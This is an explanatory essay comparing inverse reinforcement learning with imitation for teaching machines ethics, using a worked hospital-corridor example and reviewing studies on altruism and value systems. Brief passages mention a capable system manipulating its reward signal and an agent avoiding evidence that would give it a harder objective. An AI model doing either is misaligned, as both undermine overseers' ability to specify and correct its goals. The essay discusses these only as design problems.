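# Learning Ethics from Human Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Case Against Imitation

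## Copying behaviour and inferring the reason for it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from a record of what someone did. A reward function is a scoring rule under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. Imitation, or behaviour cloning, learns the behaviour directly, without a scoring rule. Engineers adopted both because people can often show how to do a task, such as driving, that they could not specify in a program. Decent conduct seems similar, since most adults get through an ordinary day without wronging anyone much, yet nobody has written down a complete specification of how they do it. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to get machines to behave ethically, have therefore looked to the same methods.

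Researchers disagree about what a machine should learn from watching people. Some want it to infer the values behind the behaviour, and others the explicit rules that people follow. Critics of both approaches argue that a machine should start from principles somebody has justified, not from behaviour. Still others think that well-chosen examples can teach ethics much as they teach a craft.

Inverse reinforcement learning began as a technical problem. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces it to control theory, where Kalman's 1964 work was called "inverse optimal control", and credits the newer name to Russell in 1998. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem in the form most researchers still use: given observed, optimal behaviour, find a reward function that the behaviour maximises.

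### A decision problem in a hospital corridor

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry linen at night from a store room to the nurses' station. The shorter route is 4 steps long and passes the door of a sleeping patient. The longer route begins with a left turn, takes 6 steps and avoids that door. Camera recordings show that staff take the longer route 9 times in 10.

Each recorded trip is a demonstration, which is a sequence of situations and the action the person took in each. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "At the junction, turn left" is a policy, and so is "at the junction, turn left nine times in ten". A reward function scores situations or actions, and the agent tries to maximize its total score over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for a policy that achieves a high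 total, while IRL starts from demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain them.

The usual frame for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Gleave and Toyer (2022) define it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a time horizon, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The agent maximises its expected return:

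E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

In the corridor, nothing is random, the horizon is a single trip and γ is 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards along the route. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward also depends only on these, which makes it hard to represent norms that depend on history, such as the duty to pay rent in the blog post *AI Ethics* (2017), which holds only if the tenant has not yet paid this month.

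Scoring every spot in the hospital separately would be tedious and would teach little about any other building. Designers instead describe situations by features, measurable properties to which the reward function gives weights. Two will do here: the number of steps and the number of sleeping patients' doors passed. The short route then has the feature counts (4, 1) and the detour has (6, 0), and the reward for a route is

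w·f(path) = w_step × steps + w_door × doors passed.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) made the same assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the expert is maximising a weighted sum of known features. The designers have to specify those features beforehand, so if they never thought to include the sleeping patient, the system can't learn that feature from any amount of footage.

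### Copying the action

Imitation treats each recorded situation as a question and what the person did as the answer. This is supervised learning, the same method a program uses to learn to label photographs from examples that people have labelled. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, break it into four steps: collect the demonstrations, choose a form for the policy (such as a neural network), choose a loss function that measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and adjust the policy to minimise the loss.

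In the corridor, the policy that best fits the data under the standard log loss turns left at the junction with probability 0.9. Designers who want more consistent behaviour can have the robot always choose the most likely action, so that it turns left every time. In both cases, the policy contains no information about why anyone turns left.

Copying behaviour can work without inferring the reason for it. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN, a self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, among the first successes of this approach. Its network, which had one hidden layer of five units, mapped camera images directly to driving actions, and a vehicle using it drove itself across North America.

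### Inferring the reward

IRL reaches a policy by a longer road. Most versions go round a loop:

1. Guess a weight for each feature.
2. Compute how an agent would behave if it pursued the reward that those weights define.
3. Compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, for instance by comparing average feature counts.
4. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and go back to step 2.

The second step makes the method need a lot of computation, because every pass round the loop means solving a decision problem from scratch. It also has trouble explaining human behaviour, since an agent that strictly maximised its reward would take the better route every time, whereas the staff vary, going around 9 times in 10. Unless the two routes tie, no weights would make a strict maximiser behave this way.

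In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dealt with this by assigning a probability to every path. They required the average feature counts under those probabilities to equal the average counts in the demonstrations. In a building with dozens of routes, many sets of probabilities would meet this requirement. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it shows no preference among paths beyond what the feature counts require.

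The reward function drops out of the algebra. To maximise the entropy −Σ P log P while holding the feature counts fixed, one introduces a multiplier for each feature and sets the derivative with respect to each P(path) to zero. What remains is log P(path) = w·f(path) + constant, or

P(path) ∝ exp(w·f(path)).

The multipliers w began as devices for enforcing a match. Gleave and Toyer point out that they can equally be read as the weights of a reward function, one that gives an agent reason to behave as the demonstrators did. Under the formula, two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's odds by e, about 2.7. (Where chance affects what an action leads to, the simple formula needs amending. Gleave and Toyer recommend a variant that uses "causal" entropy, since the plain version is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.)

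Fitting the weights means making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight, is remarkably simple:

gradient = average feature counts in the demonstrations − average feature counts the model expects.

If the staff pass the sleeping patient's door less often than the current weights predict, the door's weight should fall. If they pass it more often, it should rise. When the observed and predicted averages agree, the gradient is zero and the search stops.

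To apply this to the corridor, we fix the weight of a step at −1. The staff pass the door on 0.1 of their trips. Different guesses for the door's weight give the following results.

| Door's weight | Reward, past the door | Reward, around | Predicted share past the door | Demonstrated minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 88% | −0.78 |
| −2 | −6 | −6 | 50% | −0.40 |
| −5 | −9 | −6 | 5% | +0.05 |
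| −4.2 | −8.2 | −6 | 10% | 0.00 |

When the door's weight is zero, the model predicts that most people will take the short cut, and the large negative gradient lowers the weight. A guess of −5 is too low. We can also solve for the weight directly. Odds of 9 to 1 require −6 − (−4 + w_door) = ln 9, so w_door = −2 − ln 9, or about −4.2.

### When the detour grows

Suppose building works lengthen the detour from 6 steps to 10. The reward for going around falls to −10, while the short route still scores −8.2. The odds of going around become exp(−1.8) to 1, so the inferred reward predicts that staff will do it only about 14% of the time. The copied policy, "turn left", still goes around. The version that turns left nine times in ten also keeps doing so if the detour's length is not one of its inputs.

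Which of the two is right depends on why the staff go around, and the footage does not show that. They may regard the patient's sleep as one consideration among several, worth a short walk and no more, in which case most of them will start cutting past the door when the detour gets long enough. Or they may regard going around as simply what one does. IRL in this form cannot represent the second possibility. It treats the norm as a preference to be weighed against walking distance, and predicts that most people will take the short route once the detour is more than 4.2 steps longer.

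Better behaviour would have changed the result surprisingly little. If the staff had gone around the door 99 times in 100, its weight would have been about −6.6. With a tenth as many lapses, the break-even detour would have grown by only 2.4 steps, from 8.2 to 10.6. The norm would be absolute in the model only if nobody ever passed the door, and then no finite weight would fit.

Copying is not generally safer than inferring the reward. If the patient goes home, leaving the room empty, the door feature drops to zero and a robot using the inferred reward sensibly takes the short route 88% of the time. A robot that learned only "turn left" still takes the detour, even though there is no longer a patient in the room.

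The weight of −1 per step was an assumption, and it cannot be tested with footage from this one corridor. A step weight of −0.5 with a door weight of −3.2 reproduces the 9-in-10 split just as well, and so does −0.1 with −2.4. But when the detour is 10 steps long, the first pair predicts that 55% of staff will go around and the second predicts 86%, compared with 14% under the original assumption. Inferred rewards are generally ambiguous in this way. Watching staff choose between a short and a long route with no patient nearby would help, because those choices depend only on the step weight.

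Larger data sets contain many such comparisons. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of trips by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and number of turns of each kind. They converted the learned weights into seconds, assuming 65 miles an hour on interstates, so that a turn or a mile of local road was equivalent to an amount of driving time. The predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes drivers took on trips held back from training, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers want the fastest road. The method also beat two rival forms of IRL. The result shows that inferred weights can predict people's choices better than a crude guess about their motives, but not whether they predict better than copying, because the comparison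 did not include a policy copied directly from the drivers.

A learner can predict what people do without knowing what they care about. Once its feature counts match the demonstrators', it earns as much reward as they would under any weights on those features, including the true ones, so its performance does not depend on which weights it found. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". That is enough for a robot delivering linen in an unchanged building. But Ng and Russell had also proposed IRL as a way to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Learning human values from behaviour requires identifying that reward, and matching performance is not enough to do so.

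### What people do, what they expect, and what is right

The −4.2 summarises what the staff did, but it doesn't show whether they were following a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses "norms" for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. These rules show up in common patterns of behaviour, and social sanctions help to keep them in place. The entry's 2020 version gives examples ranging from bans on theft and promise-breaking to how close to stand to someone in conversation. So a pattern of behaviour can be a sign of a norm, but staff might also go around because the floor by the door is usually wet.

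The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, about what other people do, from normative expectations, about what others think one should do, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild* explains. Footage of people walking provides evidence about empirical expectations. But a record of positions and turns leaves out evidence of normative expectations, such as a glare or a quiet word to the colleague who clattered past.

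A norm may also be bad. The staff might avoid the door because they wrongly believe the patient is contagious, or because they look down on people like the patient. They might expect one another to keep away and disapprove of anyone who did not. The footage would be the same, and the door's weight would still be −4.2. A robot that acted on that weight would join in shunning the patient. Whether a norm is morally justified depends on the reasons for it, which the fitting procedure does not examine.

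People also fall short of norms they accept. *AI Ethics* notes that people do not always do what is right, and doubts that even enthusiasts for IRL would have a robot learn morality from observation alone. The maximum-entropy model does allow for lapses, but Gleave and Toyer explain that it treats departures from the best action as random mistakes. The nurse who took the short route may have been careless, or she may have been running to an emergency. In that case she made no mistake; she had a good reason, but the designers had included no feature for it.

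The word "normative" can cause confusion because decision theorists use it in their own sense. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines a normative model as one that specifies the best behaviour relative to some utility function, and a descriptive model as one that captures behaviour as it is. The utility function need not be ethical, so a model of how best to commit burglary could be normative. Research on machine ethics sometimes blurs a related distinction, between preferences and ethical norms. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), found that some studies of learning human norms seemed to be about preferences and had no particular ethical force. The review's example is a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes.

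### Two meanings of "imitation learning"

Roboticists mostly use "imitation learning" for any method that learns from demonstrations. Osa and colleagues divide the field into two major classes, behaviour cloning and IRL, as do Gammelli and colleagues. Ziebart and colleagues present maximum-entropy IRL as a solution to "problems of imitation learning". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), a paper on building moral character into machines, also describes IRL as one method of imitation learning from exemplars. Jarrett and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for replicating an expert's actions. They use "apprenticeship learning" for trying to match the expert's returns, usually through IRL.

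Everyone who applies IRL to ethics is doing imitation learning in the wide sense. The claim that nobody considers imitation as a route to machine ethics is therefore false in that sense, and could be true only if "imitation" means cloning.

The review by Vishwanath and colleagues is weak support for the narrower claim. Its table of learning frameworks lists seven papers under IRL and its variants, thirteen under methods that train an agent on several objectives at once, and has no row for behaviour cloning. But the reviewers searched only for papers containing the phrase "reinforcement learning" and then discarded those that did not focus on it, so they would probably have missed a study that taught a machine ethics purely by copying good conduct.

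## The view that machines should infer values and not copy acts

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early proposal to learn human values through IRL, but they did not discuss imitation. They wanted a way to give goals to systems that might one day act powerfully in many areas of life, and they doubted that anyone could write those goals down. They pointed out that nobody could turn a whole body of law into a utility function, and that a literal version would work badly anyway because the law relies on people with shared background values to apply it flexibly. Rewarding a system for good behaviour has a different flaw, since a capable enough system may learn to manipulate its reward signal. With IRL, the system would instead watch someone who acts more or less rationally and work out what that person prefers.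 Russell and his colleagues said only that IRL "may offer a viable approach", and they mentioned others, including methods modelled on how people acquire ethical values.

In slides for a later talk, Russell (2017) reduced the view to three ideas. A robot's only objective should be to realise human values as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. Russell also described a value function as a "succinct explanation" of what an agent does, which is a reason to look for the values behind the behaviour. In the hospital, two weights cover every junction, while a table of copied turns needs an entry for each.

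The view also assumes that a reward function is the right kind of thing to represent a moral value. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018), which imagines software learning its job by watching a human archivist, accepts this premise with the word "assumably" and recommends IRL. Much of the later disagreement is about whether the premise is true.

A machine that infers what someone values can also act differently from that person. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. Suppose a nurse sits down at the end of a shift. A robot that copied her would stop working too, whereas one trying to get her some rest would take over the linen. The game also changes what counts as a good demonstration. Ordinary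 IRL assumes that the human acts optimally and alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such behaviour is not the best a person can do in the game, because someone who knows that the robot is learning can teach it. The nurse might make a ten-step detour once to show how much the patient's sleep matters.

### An agent that does not know what is ethical

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, built this uncertainty into the decision problem. They used a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot see the whole state, so it assigns probabilities to the hidden part and revises them as observations come in. The hidden part includes the true "ethical utility function", the score that the agent ought to maximise. The agent therefore treats what is ethical, like whether a room is on fire, as a fact about which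 it has incomplete evidence.

This arrangement solves a problem that Stuart Armstrong found in an earlier design. If an agent's objective changes with its beliefs, the agent may avoid evidence that would give it a harder objective. In the version by Abel and colleagues, the objective stays fixed and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so avoiding evidence does not make the task easier.

They tried the idea on two toy dilemmas. In Armstrong's "Cake or Death", the agent starts with even odds on whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer.

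| What the agent does | Score if baking is ethical | Score if killing is ethical | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kills at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Asks, then acts | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking scores highest, which is sensible. The middle row is less reassuring because it shows that the same agent, with nobody to ask, would kill three people. It would prefer killing until the probability that killing is ethical fell below one in four. The set-up includes no penalty for killing wrongly, and a penalty of more than 2 would make baking the better guess at even odds. The agent's good behaviour therefore depends on probabilities and scores that the designers supply before it has learned anything.

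In the second dilemma, "Burning Room", a robot's owner sends it to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot 7 times in 10. The long route avoids the flames, but the delay gives the object a 5% chance of burning. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot, and asking reduces the reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but their own figures support this only for some starting beliefs. They value the long route at 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. Asking first yields 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object, even when later rewards count in full. If the robot considers both preferences equally likely, asking averages 5.6, so taking the long route without asking is slightly better. Asking is better only if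 the robot already believes there is more than a 5 in 8 chance that the owner prefers the object.

In both experiments, "ask" stands in for the process of finding out what people value. The answer is always true and complete, and the agent infers nothing from behaviour. Abel and colleagues suggest that IRL, human feedback or instructions in ordinary language could replace "ask". They leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree.

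### The reasons against copying

Other writers argue explicitly against copying, and some of their arguments are also objections to IRL. *AI Ethics* argues for IRL over copying because a learner may not see a demonstration for every situation it meets and may be unable to do what the demonstrator did, as when a robot on wheels watches a person with legs.

According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), an advantage of IRL is that the learner can use the inferred reward to work out which behaviour would succeed in an unfamiliar situation. The robot can use its weights for steps and doors to decide what to do at a junction that nobody has filmed. A copied policy has to extrapolate from the junctions in the footage, and its small errors may take the robot further and further from anything the staff did. But the weights help only where the same features apply. A weight on sleeping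 patients' doors does not help the robot with a doctor asleep in the staff room. *AI Ethics* raises this problem with IRL, noting that a reward function belongs to the environment in which the agent learned it, and that it is unclear how to translate the function to an environment with quite different states, even if the moral principles are similar.

IRL handles a difference in bodies better than imitation does, provided that the reward concerns results and not movements. The reward in the hospital example concerns movements, since it counts doors passed. The nurses wear soft shoes, so if the robot's wheels rattle, each pass by the door will disturb the patient more than a nurse's would, and the weight of −4.2 will be too weak. Noise at the bedside would have been a better feature to carry over, because doors passed is only a stand-in for it. A value-alignment project funded by the Future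 of Life Institute planned to extend IRL to humans and machines with different sets of possible actions, so its designers evidently did not think the basic method covered this case.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a different objection, that nobody can explain copied behaviour by the ethical principles underneath it. An engineer asked why a cloned robot turns left can only point to the footage it learned from. This is a serious fault in a machine that is supposed to be accountable, but it is not limited to copying. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues class cooperative IRL as imitation too, because it learns to behave as people would like without representing particular values. They add that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to named values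 either. In IRL, a weight of −4.2 could stand for kindness or for fear of infection, and *AI Ethics* likewise objects that the method yields only a relation between numbers, which gets harder to read as the description of the world gets richer.

They propose starting with a list of named values, and they test this remedy in two simulated settings. The system learns a separate reward for each value and then learns how much weight each person gives to each. Explanations in terms of "safety" or "efficiency" are possible because someone put those words on the list. The remedy therefore answers the complaint through these labels, which inferring a reward does not supply.

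Copying people also reproduces their lapses and prejudices. *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, warns that learning systems copy the biases of whoever supplies the training data and probably magnify them. This is not a reason to prefer IRL, however. *AI Ethics* applies the point about lapses to every method that learns from observed behaviour, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats flawed experts as a concern for all forms of imitation, including IRL.

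Imitation and reward inference differ little in the corridor example. A robot that copies how often the staff take each route passes the sleeping patient's door on one trip in ten. A robot that always copies their most common action never passes it, and neither does one that strictly maximises the inferred reward. Both methods can therefore filter out an occasional lapse, but if the staff passed the door six times in ten, the last two robots would pass it every time. Choosing better demonstrators would help, though *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* notes that a designer must choose between training on a few of the very best examples and accepting many of lower quality.

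A learned reward can pick up people's moral habits as well as their carelessness. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, human raters gave feedback to an agent that was meant to follow utilitarianism and choose the action with the best overall outcome. The raters rewarded what looked like heroism, and the agent learned to sacrifice itself. Its accuracy by the utilitarian standard recovered once the researchers removed the human feedback. The study did not test IRL, because the agent learned from ratings rather than demonstrations, but it does show that learning from a reward does not protect a machine from the habits of the people who shaped that reward. Those habits may not have been a fault, since many people who are not utilitarians admire self-sacrifice.

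### Whether researchers pass over imitation

The stronger claim, that imitation is generally not considered for learning ethics, is hard to find in print. The closest is a remark in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had proposed using "ordinary human data to learn ethical behaviors". Taken literally, this means nobody had proposed either IRL from human behaviour or cloning, but Russell and colleagues had already proposed the former. The paper's own method also relies on something close to copying. According to Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Computational Machine Ethics*, it combines human feedback into a policy, compares the agent's policy with that one to identify ethically relevant actions, and gives the agent extra reward for them.

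Some researchers clearly considered imitation. *The Virtuous Machine* presents two ways for a machine to learn good character: imitating exemplars, in a broad sense that includes IRL, and learning from its own experience. It argues that the records of history's great moral figures are probably too small for imitation, and their situations too unlike today's, so it proposes crowd-sourcing new examples of behaviour in benchmark situations. One of the IRL algorithms that Abel and colleagues suggest adding to their agent comes from "Between imitation and intention learning", a 2015 paper by two of them, MacGlashan and Littman, so they can hardly have overlooked imitation.

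The table in the systematic review by Vishwanath and colleagues has no row for imitation, but this is weaker evidence for the claim than it appears, because the search terms favoured IRL. The reviewers searched seven databases for papers that contained "reinforcement learning" and at least one of eight phrases such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment". Any paper that names inverse reinforcement learning contains the first phrase, while a paper on behaviour cloning may not.

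Even so, the table does not show that the field prefers IRL, since ordinary reinforcement learning has fourteen entries and IRL and its variants have only seven. Those seven papers also vary in how well they fit the label. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, clearly belongs there, because it describes an agent that infers norms from human demonstrations in a simulated search and rescue. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* is a poor fit. It calls reward functions learned through IRL "one popular approach" to moral and social norms, but objects to representing norms as rewards. Its own method compares norm-following behaviour with a policy that encodes what people did, which is the kind of policy that imitation produces.

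Zhong and colleagues did not confine their survey to reinforcement learning, and the result is nearly the reverse. Their table of decision methods has a row for supervised learning and none for IRL. It lists four works:

- Guarini (2006) trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable.
- Howard and Muntean (2017) combined neural networks with an evolutionary search and applied them to a lifeboat dilemma.
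- Jiang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi, which answers questions about the ethics of everyday situations.
- Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) modelled individual people's choices in the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable car accidents that collected over 40 million decisions, and merged the models into a collective one.

All four learn from people's answers without trying to recover a reward function from conduct, but they mostly copy judgements. Guarini's network returns a verdict on a case, whereas a cloned policy returns an action to take in a situation. A robot could use such verdicts to choose among its options without anyone having shown it how to behave. The survey also includes a framework by Svegliato and colleagues (2021) that is closer to copying conduct, in which an agent may take an action if it follows a course that a moral exemplar took. Abel and colleagues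 objected that the rules of Guarini's network were opaque and that it could learn different rules for two people if one appeared more often in the training data.

Some philosophers think that machine ethics relies far too much on imitation. *Machine Ethics* (2023) criticises what it calls "the reduction of ethics to the imitation of majoritarian behavior". Developers of language models routinely train them to imitate people. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains in its textbook that after general training these models are often trained further to follow instructions, using a human expert's examples. They also learn to imitate whatever tact or honesty the expert's answers contain.

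The claim is closest to the truth for the researchers who, from about 2015, approached value alignment through reinforcement learning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) recounts that IRL was prominent enough among them to prompt a paper against relying on it as the only method. When these researchers mentioned cloning, they usually did so to explain why IRL was better. For machine ethics as a whole, the claim is wrong if it covers copied judgements. If it covers only copied conduct, neither survey is enough to settle it, though the exemplar-following agents show that "never" is too strong.

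## What inverse reinforcement learning has learned about altruism, values and limits

So far the case for inferring values has rested mostly on arguments and toy problems, but there are also experiments, including one with human demonstrators. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether an agent could learn how generous a group of people is by watching them play a video game, and whether it would carry that generosity into a different task.

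### Giving away onions

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, meaning that they give more weight to the group's welfare, so the researchers predicted that the Latino participants would share more.

Everyone played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game about cooking against the clock. Each soup takes three onions and earns ten points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. The left-hand chef has onions nearby, while the right-hand chef must walk much further to get them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this uses time they could have spent making more soup.

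Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. They did not know that the other chef was a computer program. When the program was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, when the participants had the long walk, it gave onions to a randomly chosen half of them and none to the rest.

In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. The difference was statistically significant, but sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations (0.21 and 0.28) larger than the averages. By the third round, the groups no longer differed significantly.

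Sharing also depended on recent experience. People who received help in the second round shared about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first, while those who received none barely changed how much they shared. If a minute with a helpful partner can change sharing this much, first-round sharing is a rather unsteady measure of a culture's values. Gender also complicates the comparison, because women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group. Men shared more than women, and this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. The cultural difference remained when Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics, but they don't describe making a similar adjustment to the data their agents learned from.

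### Turning the games into rewards

The training data came from the first round. The researchers extracted each stretch of play from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Of the 2,958 stretches, 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. The researchers sorted the stretches into a Latino set and a White set. For reference, they also made one set with only sharing and another with only cooking.

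For each set they trained a small neural network to score situations in the game. Its 18 numerical inputs included the chef's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, whether an onion was on the bridge, and whether the other chef was holding one. The training used the same loop as the corridor example, but a network can combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

Both groups' networks gave high scores to onions in the chef's own pot, which is the goal of the game. The Latino network gave higher scores than the White one to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion. To summarise this in one number, the researchers rescaled the rewards and divided the average reward per step along a sharing route by the average along a cooking route. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest "sharing ratio", followed by the Latino agent, the White agent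 and the agent trained only on cooking.

The method therefore picked up the difference between the groups, but imitation would have done so too. A policy that copied how often each group took onions to the bridge would show the same difference, and Oliveira and colleagues concede that supervised learning would also have given each group an agent that matched its average behaviour. They did not report building one. The only other agents in the paper and its appendices are the two reference agents, which also learned by IRL. So the experiment shows that IRL can learn a group's average generosity in this game, but it provides no evidence that IRL does so better than copying.

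### New kitchens and a new task

The researchers first tested whether the learned rewards would work in situations nobody had demonstrated by trying them in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

However, no human played these layouts, so the result can't show whether either agent shared as much as its group would have. It shows only that the more generous agent stayed more generous than the other. Perhaps most people stop sharing once the bridge is far enough away, or perhaps distance hardly matters to them. The sharing ratio also compares scores under the learned reward rather than counting onions given away.

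The second test was the "keep or donate" problem, in which the agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbour starts with 2. Each loses 1 or 2 units to expenses at every step. The agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units every 6 to 10 steps, and the neighbour receives 2 units at the same moments, which is far too little to cover its expenses. At each of 100 steps, the agent chooses whether to keep its money or give the neighbour one unit.

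Each agent received a reward of 1 for having money, a penalty of 1 for running out, and a further reward when its neighbour had money. The size of this third reward was taken from the cooking game, and was 0.08 for the White agent and 0.27 for the Latino agent. Each agent then learned a policy through ordinary reinforcement learning. The Latino agent donated more often, and both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the neighbour had run out.

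The researchers themselves made the connection that lets generosity appear to carry over from soup to money. They treated an onion and a unit of money as "resources" and matched the features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", which seems reasonable. For "I have the resource" they used "onions in pot", although their list of features included "agent has onion", which looks like a closer match. An onion in the pot is arguably more like money already spent. A different pairing could have produced different weights, and the paper does not report trying one.

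Given the weights of 0.08 and 0.27, the result was not very surprising, since an agent that gets a larger bonus for keeping its neighbour solvent has more reason to give. The agent did not do the hard part of the problem, which was to recognise that sharing an onion and donating money are the same kind of act. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the result assumes somebody or something can generalise the features, and that hand-made features may introduce bias.

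No participants played the donation game either. The researchers suggest having people play it, and say the agents would be culturally misaligned if their choices didn't match people's. A study they cite by the anthropologist Lee Cronk gives some reason to worry about a mismatch. In it, Maasai men played a standard economic game of trust differently when Cronk described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. If the way a game is described changes how people play it, then how generous people are with onions may be a poor guide to how they would treat money.

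The game also offered only one altruistic choice, whether to give an onion, and little depended on it because the payment did not vary with the number of soups. The researchers called giving an onion altruism, but they did not ask participants about their beliefs or intentions. One player might have shared out of sympathy and another because an exclamation mark on the screen signalled a request for one. The 18 numbers did not include whether the other chef had called for help, so the network had no direct way to tell these players apart.

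### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

The cooking experiment put everything a group cared about into one score, which people then had to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead use a separate reward for each value on their list. They assume that everyone shares these rewards, together called the "grounding", and that people differ only in how much weight they give each value. A person's weights make up their "value system".

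They illustrate this with a driver choosing between two routes. The numbers are negative because they stand for costs in time and fuel.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By the highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver cares twice as much about efficiency, and the city route is more efficient, but the highway still scores higher overall because it saves so much fuel. The weights also mean little without the units. If the designers measured fuel on a scale that doubled the numbers, the same weights would describe a driver who cared more about sustainability.

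The first stage of learning is to find out what each value means. IRL is not well suited to this, because watching somebody choose the best option reveals little about how they would rank the others. If a person always picks A over B and C, any reward that puts A on top will fit, whether B is nearly as good or terrible. So the system learns from comparisons instead. An expert looks at two courses of action and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first serves a certain value, with 0.5 for a tie. The model assumes that this number is

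y = exp(A₁) / (exp(A₁) + exp(A₂)),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two scores on that value. For sustainability in the example, the city route would get 0.31 against the highway. A neural network adjusts its own scores until they reproduce the experts' numbers. The strength of each preference matters as well as its direction, because the second stage will trade one value against another, and for that the system needs to know by how much a route is better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the ratings are exact, and a chain of comparisons links all the examples, the learned scores for those examples differ from the true ones only by a constant.

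The second stage, IRL, keeps the meanings fixed and looks for the weights that best explain one person's behaviour. There are only two or three weights, so this is a much smaller problem than learning a whole reward function.

The researchers tested both stages in simulation. The first test used a high-rise fire with 1,200 possible situations and two values. "Professionalism" meant following good firefighting practice, and "proximity" meant saving lives even at great risk. After 10,000 rated comparisons for each value, the learned meanings predicted over 98% of preferences between pairs of action sequences, however the two values were weighted. The second stage then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters almost exactly. For example, it estimated weights of 0.401 and 0.601 for a firefighter who gave professionalism 0.4 and proximity 0.6.

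The second test used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The system learned the meanings of the values almost perfectly, and its simulated drivers chose the same routes as the originals, apart from ties. It learned the weights of the values less accurately.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
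|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | over 99% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

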